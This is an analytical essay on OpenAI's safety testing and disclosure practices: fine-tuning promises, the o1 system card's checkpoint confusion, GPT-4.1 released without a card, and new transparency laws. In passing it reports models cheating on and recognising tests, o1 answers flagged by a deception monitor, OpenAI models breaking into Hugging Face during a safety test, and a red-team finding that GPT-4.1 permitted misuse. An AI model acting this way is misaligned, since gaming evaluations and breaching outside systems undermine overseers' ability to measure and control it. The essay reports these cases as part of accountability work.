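The o3-mini system card supports his claim. The only fine-tuned model in its results was GPT-4o (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI tested 16 combinations of model and software on three laboratory tasks: using AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein structures; finding the Ebola virus's genetic sequence online; and ordering DNA from a supplier. Fine-tuned GPT-4o succeeded 10% of the time on the AlphaFold task and never on the other two. Ordinary o3-mini found the sequence 92% to 100% of the time.

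Although its numbers look unimpressive, the fine-tuned model was the only one of the 16 combinations that ever completed the AlphaFold task. Its 10% success rate there is one success in ten attempts, which is too little to prove that fine-tuning helped. It is still odd that OpenAI reported no results from fine-tuning o3-mini, the obvious next experiment, since o3-mini was already much better at two of the three tasks.

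To test o3-mini, OpenAI had 46 biology experts compare the answers of several models with those of human specialists, gave seven experts a week with a version that did not refuse, and had ten radiological and nuclear experts hold 123 conversations with it. Eight of those conversations first received a High rating, which reviewers later lowered. OpenAI also said it had used "custom model training" where relevant. The versions it described were trained not to refuse, but the system card does not show that any were trained in virology or another dangerous subject.

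OpenAI told the Financial Times that there was no agreed recipe for approaches such as fine-tuning, but that it was confident its methods were the best it could manage and that its reports were open about them. The point about the recipe is reasonable, since researchers could argue for months over the right data and amount of training. But OpenAI's promise of fine-tuned versions in the beta did not depend on an agreed recipe, and in its published reply it did not say it had made them for o1 or o3-mini. It may have run tests that it never published, which the beta would have allowed. If it did not, it broke a written commitment, and this is the best-supported charge of a broken commitment in the dispute over testing.

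OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025, the day after version 2 of its Preparedness Framework replaced the beta and narrowed the fine-tuning promise. The new text therefore governed the release, although much of the testing must have taken place under the old one. In its report on o3, OpenAI again gave a helpful-only model as its example of custom training. It also warned that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, a capability that would put them in the High category. A fine-tuned test would be most useful for a model that close to the threshold.

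OpenAI did run such tests later that year on gpt-oss, a set of models whose weights it released. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) describes fine-tuning them as an attacker would, to see whether they could reach High capability in areas such as biology or cybersecurity. Outside assessors spent several weeks reviewing the method and prompted changes to it, but they did not repeat the experiments, which required equipment few of them had. For GPT-5, which customers reach through OpenAI's servers, the company described giving testers versions with fewer safeguards but mentioned no fine-tuning of this kind. This matches the distinction made in version 2. The gpt-oss tests also show that by 2025 OpenAI could do this work without an agreed method.

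### More days, or earlier tests?

On the day o3 came out, Adler proposed a "minimum testing period" for frontier AI, arguing that safety should not put a company behind its rivals. A minimum binding on every company would address the competitive pressure that the Financial Times' sources blamed for rushed testing. It would also give outsiders something to check, which OpenAI's framework has never done.

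A longer wait before release would do little about the dangers inside the company that METR had described in January 2025. METR worried that a model might be stolen, that staff might misuse it, and that it might pursue its own aims while employees used it for research. Testing just before launch suits products such as cars and toys, which pose most of their risk once customers have them. METR wanted companies to forecast a model's abilities before training it and, at the very least, to test for dangerous ones before staff used it widely. It also wanted them to disclose dangerous capabilities in unreleased models, and it still considered tests before release necessary.

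The beta version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework promised tests throughout training. OpenAI said it had run them on o3, with a final automated round on the versions it was preparing to launch. If so, counting only the last week before release understates how much testing the company did. Outside testers, though, mostly saw models near the end of this process and depended on OpenAI for access. Their contracts also require them to submit findings to OpenAI for approval before publishing, which the company says protects confidential information and ensures accuracy.

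By July 2026 the time pressure had spread well beyond one company. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some testers said they now had days instead of weeks, but it did not name the developers responsible. Researchers often shared a single connection to a model and soon reached its usage limit, so they could not run large tests even in the time they had. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, said testers had to stay on companies' "good side" because companies gave access voluntarily. He also said models were cheating more and learning to recognise tests, which makes each day of testing less informative.

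A week before that report, OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a safety test. The breach strongly supported METR's argument, since the harm came before release and from the testing itself. More days in the same test environment could have increased the exposure. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, wrote that public release was "no longer the important barrier for harm". Some evaluators wanted outside testing during training.

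OpenAI did delay the launch of a model called Astra that August over concerns that hackers might use it to overwhelm human defenders, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, OpenAI said a model must now pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff and another before release. METR had asked for testing at the first of these points almost two years earlier.

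## Whether the system cards were accurate and complete: GPT-4o, o1 and GPT-4.1

Outsiders learn how OpenAI's models did in safety tests mainly from what the company publishes, and it published very little about GPT-4o at first. When it launched the model on 13 May 2024, it said only that GPT-4o did not score above medium risk in any category. It later added a short "Risk Scorecard", dated 8 May, to the launch page, with a single overall rating of medium both before and after safeguards.

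Zach Stein-Perlman pointed out that the beta framework had promised a rating for each category of risk. OpenAI published those ratings, and the tests behind them, in a full system card on 8 August, 87 days after the launch. Only persuasion had reached medium risk. Stein-Perlman welcomed the card.

The scorecard on the launch page fell short of OpenAI's written promise because it left out the categories. The delay is less clearly a breach, because OpenAI had promised to update its scorecard frequently but had set no deadline.

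### The o1 card and its correction

OpenAI published the *o1 System Card* (2024) on 5 December, the day it released o1, and the argument was about which model the card described. In the card, o1 scored lower on some tests than o1-preview, the early version from September. One set of tests required the models to break into deliberately vulnerable computer systems and find a hidden piece of text. Given 12 attempts at each task, o1 solved 46% of the high-school challenges, 13% of the university ones and 13% of the professional ones, compared with 50%, 25% and 16% for o1-preview. In a set of machine-learning competitions, o1-preview won at least a bronze medal 37% of the time when it had ten attempts, about 13 points more than o1.

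The analyst Dylan Patel publicly asked what OpenAI had done to make the model worse. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon replied that the company had run some of the tests on an earlier checkpoint that was worse at following instructions, and that the released o1 was better than o1-preview "in every meaningful way". Roon was not sure why OpenAI had not explained this. Roon added that staff had to write more system cards because progress was so fast, and that the Preparedness tests were meant more to certify that a model was not dangerous than to show off its abilities.

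Zvi Mowshowitz had drafted a review of the card when he learned this. He rewrote it as *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, arguing that apart from the outside testers' reports, the public had no proper system card for the released model. He sent OpenAI a draft on 11 December and had received no substantive reply two days later.

On 19 December OpenAI added a section to the card explaining which version it had used for which tests. The table compares that explanation with the original.

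| Tests | Version, according to the added section | What the original disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals, jailbreaks, hallucinations, bias | Released on 5 December | No version given |
| Safety of the model's written reasoning | Released on 5 December | Answers from o1-preview |
| Performance in other languages | Released on 5 December | No version given |
| Preparedness tests, including hacking | Near-final checkpoint | "Near-final" model |
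| Outside red-teaming | Near-final checkpoint | "Various snapshots" |

OpenAI had therefore disclosed the most important fact from the start. The original system card introduced the Preparedness results by saying that the model tested was near-final and that production figures might vary. But a reader who went straight to the hacking scores would have found them labelled simply as o1's, with no indication that the released model might do better.

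The added section supports Mowshowitz on the Preparedness tests, since none of those results came from the version customers received. These tests matter most because whether OpenAI may release a model depends on their results. OpenAI also listed no tests of o1 pro, a version it launched the same day that uses more computing power on each answer.

He was wrong on other points. He trusted the outside reports most and presumed that METR had tested the finished o1, although OpenAI had already disclosed in the original card that METR had an earlier checkpoint. He also attributed disappointing results on refusals and jailbreaks to an earlier checkpoint and hoped the finished o1 had done better, but OpenAI had run those tests on the finished o1. Its score of 92% on the harder refusal test, slightly below o1-preview's 93.4%, was a fair measure of the product.

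The correction also appeared to conflict with another part of the card. OpenAI now said it had tested the safety of the model's reasoning on the released version. Yet in both versions of the card, it described running its deception monitor on about 100,000 answers from o1-preview, then reported that the monitor had flagged 0.17% of "o1's responses". Either the description of the test or the new section is wrong, or OpenAI was using "o1" to mean the whole family of models.

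OpenAI had already released an improved o1 by the time it explained all this. According to a footnote, the new version launched on 17 December, and the card does not cover it or any later update. OpenAI also rewrote the passage on safeguards to include a newer training method, but the footnotes give a date only for the section on testing, and the page still lists 5 December as its last update.

### Could the "low" ratings have been wrong?

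OpenAI rated o1 low risk for cybersecurity and model autonomy, and medium risk for persuasion and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. A low rating relies on the model failing difficult tasks, so its accuracy depends on why the model failed.

In the original card, OpenAI attributed the gap in hacking scores largely to o1-preview being better at following instructions. In the added section, it said that the model's improvements after the near-final checkpoint were in following formats and instructions, and concluded that the earlier results still applied. Those improvements were a good reason to repeat the hacking tests, since they could have raised the low scores, but OpenAI did not report doing so.

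The effect on the rating was probably small. OpenAI had also rated o1-preview low for cybersecurity, even though it scored higher, so the released o1 would still have been rated low if it had only matched o1-preview's scores.

METR's findings are a stronger reason for doubt. The o1 checkpoint METR tested seemed to do worse than a model already on the market when it ran with basic software. After METR adapted the software, the checkpoint did about as well as people given two hours for each task. Even then, METR estimated that around 70% of the failures it saw were probably spurious, caused by problems such as misusing the tools provided, and so were weak evidence of whether the model could do the task. OpenAI had not told METR what format the model had learned to use for tools.

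Suppose a model fails 50 out of 100 tasks. If 70% of those failures are spurious, the test has not shown what the model can do on 35 tasks. A METR researcher replied to Mowshowitz that the category of spurious failures was broad and that, in experiments with earlier models, a little effort could fix about half of them. On that estimate, 17 or 18 of the 50 failures might disappear, and the score could rise from 50% to nearly 70%.

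The 70% figure applies to METR's tasks, and nobody has published a similar figure for OpenAI's hacking tests. OpenAI gave o1 more help in those tests, with up to 60 rounds of tool use per attempt. It also acknowledged that its Preparedness results were a lower bound on the risk, but Mowshowitz objected that a release decision needs an upper bound.

Mowshowitz would not have been surprised to learn that o1 deserved a medium rating in more categories, but a high rating would have surprised him. The beta framework allowed OpenAI to release models rated medium, so changing a rating from low to medium would not have changed the decision on o1. He was more worried that the same mistakes would one day lead OpenAI to rate a high-risk model medium and release it.

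### Testing a near-final model

OpenAI normally tested near-final checkpoints. In the persuasion section of the o1 card, it said it had first evaluated a near-final version of o1-preview too, then replaced those results with results from the deployed version. This made the comparison uneven, because the deployed o1-preview was compared with a near-final o1. The replacement also shows that repeating tests on a released model was feasible.

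The practice drew wider attention in April 2025, when a former member of OpenAI's technical staff told the Financial Times that it was "bad practice to release a model which is different from the one you evaluated". According to Goldbach's transcript, OpenAI answered that the checkpoints were "basically identical" to what it launched. That is hard to reconcile with Roon's account of o1, in which the difference was large enough to explain why a new model scored below an old one. OpenAI's own description of o1, as the same base model with "incremental" later improvements, is more careful and more believable.

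Stein-Perlman took a position between the two when he wrote about GPT-4o. He thought a company could skip testing the final model if it had tested a recent version and left a large enough safety margin. If a model becomes dangerous at a score of 60% on some test, for example, a company that stops at 40% leaves room for the model to improve between the last test and the release, while stopping at 59% leaves almost no room. A commenter replied that the last stage of training can change a model significantly.

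By his account, Anthropic's safety policy relied on such a margin, while OpenAI's relied on testing the model it was about to release. He later softened the second point. The beta required OpenAI to evaluate its frontier models and deploy only those that scored medium or below, which strongly suggests testing the final version but does not explicitly require it. OpenAI therefore probably did not violate the beta's wording by testing a near-final o1. But it did weaken the evidence the beta was supposed to provide, because it had no published margin to cover the difference between the tested and released versions.

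### GPT-4.1, the model without a card

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers on 14 April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the company would not publish one because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". Steven Adler considered system cards the industry's main tool for transparency, but accepted that each company decided whether and when to publish one.

When CyberScoop asked OpenAI to clarify its policy for *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing*, a spokesperson cited two documents. One was the new Preparedness Framework, which covers releases with a plausible chance of reaching a danger threshold that existing safeguards do not address. But OpenAI published that framework the day after it released GPT-4.1, and its report on o3 describes o3 and o4-mini as the first launch under it. The earlier beta version still applied to GPT-4.1. The new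 framework was therefore a poor defence for releasing GPT-4.1 without a system card, although the beta did not require one.

The other document was OpenAI's 2023 post containing the White House commitments, whose clause about the "current industry frontier" is ambiguous. If the clause refers to the frontier in July 2023, it covers GPT-4.1, which is stronger than GPT-4, and OpenAI broke its promise to publish a report. If it refers to the frontier at the time of each release, GPT-4.1 is exempt because stronger models, including OpenAI's own o1, were already on the market.

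*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the White House changed this clause when eight more companies signed in September 2023. The version they signed covered only models more powerful than the company's own most advanced one. GPT-4.1 would have been exempt under that version too, but OpenAI had signed the earlier one. The new wording suggests that the White House came to think of the frontier as something that moves, which supports OpenAI's reading but doesn't prove it.

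OpenAI's explanation is harder to reconcile with its past practice, because it had already published system cards for models that fell short of the frontier. It published the *GPT-4.5 System Card* on 27 February 2025, the day it released that model, and described GPT-4.5 as its "largest and most knowledgeable model yet". The first version of the card also said that GPT-4.5 was not a frontier model, as The Verge reported at the time, and OpenAI then removed the line. The company had also published a card for o3-mini, a small and cheap model.

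OpenAI had also published an earlier system card late. It launched deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports, on 2 February 2025 but did not publish the card until 25 February, when paying customers had been using the tool for 23 days. For GPT-4.1, OpenAI said from the beginning that it would not publish a card.

On 14 May 2025, the day OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT, Johannes Heidecke gave a fuller defence. He argued that GPT-4.1 introduced no new ways of interacting with a model and was not more intelligent than o3, so its safety considerations, though substantial, were different from those for a frontier model. This is a sensible argument for running fewer tests but a weaker one for publishing nothing. It also relies on a comparison with o3, which was not yet on sale when OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to developers.

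The same day, OpenAI opened its Safety Evaluations Hub, a web page of test results for its models, including GPT-4.1. Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* reported that the company should update it regularly. According to Investing.com's *OpenAI introduces safety evaluations hub for AI model performance tracking* (2025), the hub covers harmful content, jailbreaks, hallucinations and whether a model follows the right instructions when they conflict. eWeek found that the listed models' accuracy on one set of factual questions ranged from 9% to 59%.

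These tests roughly match those in the first half of a system card. They don't cover the second half, which assesses whether a model could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer network. The hub therefore gave GPT-4.1's users only part of what a system card would have, and a month late.

### What outsiders found in GPT-4.1

SplxAI, a company that tests AI systems for security weaknesses, compared GPT-4.1 with GPT-4o in April. It set up a chatbot posing as a financial adviser, gave it 11 safety rules and ran more than 1,000 simulated conversations. With the same instructions, GPT-4.1 was three times as likely as GPT-4o to go off topic and allow deliberate misuse.

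OpenAI had warned that GPT-4.1 needed more explicit instructions. When SplxAI added OpenAI's recommendations to its old instructions, the results did not improve and sometimes got worse. SplxAI got better results by starting again from OpenAI's guidance, but that took four to five hours and produced nearly 1,400 words of instructions. Dominik Jurinčić, one of the researchers, expected many businesses to switch from GPT-4o because OpenAI had advertised GPT-4.1 as a kind of successor. He expected most of them to carry over their old instructions.

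A company that sells such tests ran this one, which covered a single scenario and concerned ordinary misuse, not catastrophic risk. It is still a good example of what a system card is for, because customers could have read about the difference in one on the day of release, whether or not GPT-4.1 was a frontier model.

Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?* reported that OpenAI and its rival Anthropic tested each other's models that summer, including GPT-4.1. Anthropic was more concerned about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 than about o3, mainly because they complied more readily with harmful requests. The companies had relaxed some external safeguards for the tests, so the released products may have been safer.

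### A high score on the White House commitments

The best evidence in OpenAI's favour comes from Wang and colleagues, who scored 16 companies on their White House commitments. They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for public evidence on each. OpenAI came first with 25 out of 30 (83.3%), against an average of 53%. It met five of the seven public reporting requirements, missing those on limitations and appropriate uses.

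The score has little bearing on these disputes. The researchers stopped collecting evidence on 31 December 2024, before GPT-4.1 existed, and for questions about a particular model they looked only at each company's flagship. They used only what the companies had published about themselves and ignored press reports and leaks. A company could earn the point for reporting its safety evaluations without anyone checking which version of a model it had evaluated. OpenAI was more open than its competitors in 2024, but that doesn't rule out a confusing system card for o1 or a missing one for GPT-4.1.

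### From promises to law

The companies had agreed to follow the White House commitments until regulations covering the same issues came into force. California's SB 53 has covered many of those issues since January 2026. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk in the report and describe the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

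SB 53 would have settled some of the earlier arguments. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, so a company cannot exempt a model by pointing to stronger ones on the market. For any model above that threshold, publishing a card 87 days late would be illegal. OpenAI has not published the figure for GPT-4.1, so it is unknown whether that model was above the threshold. For an update like the one to o1 on 17 December, the outcome would depend on whether the changes were substantial.

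New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines for a first violation can reach $1 million.

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating the California law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the company's own framework required for models rated High in cybersecurity, Fortune reported. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were needed only if a model could also act on its own over long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous but said it was confident it had complied. The Midas Project based its accusation partly on the system card that OpenAI had published with the model.
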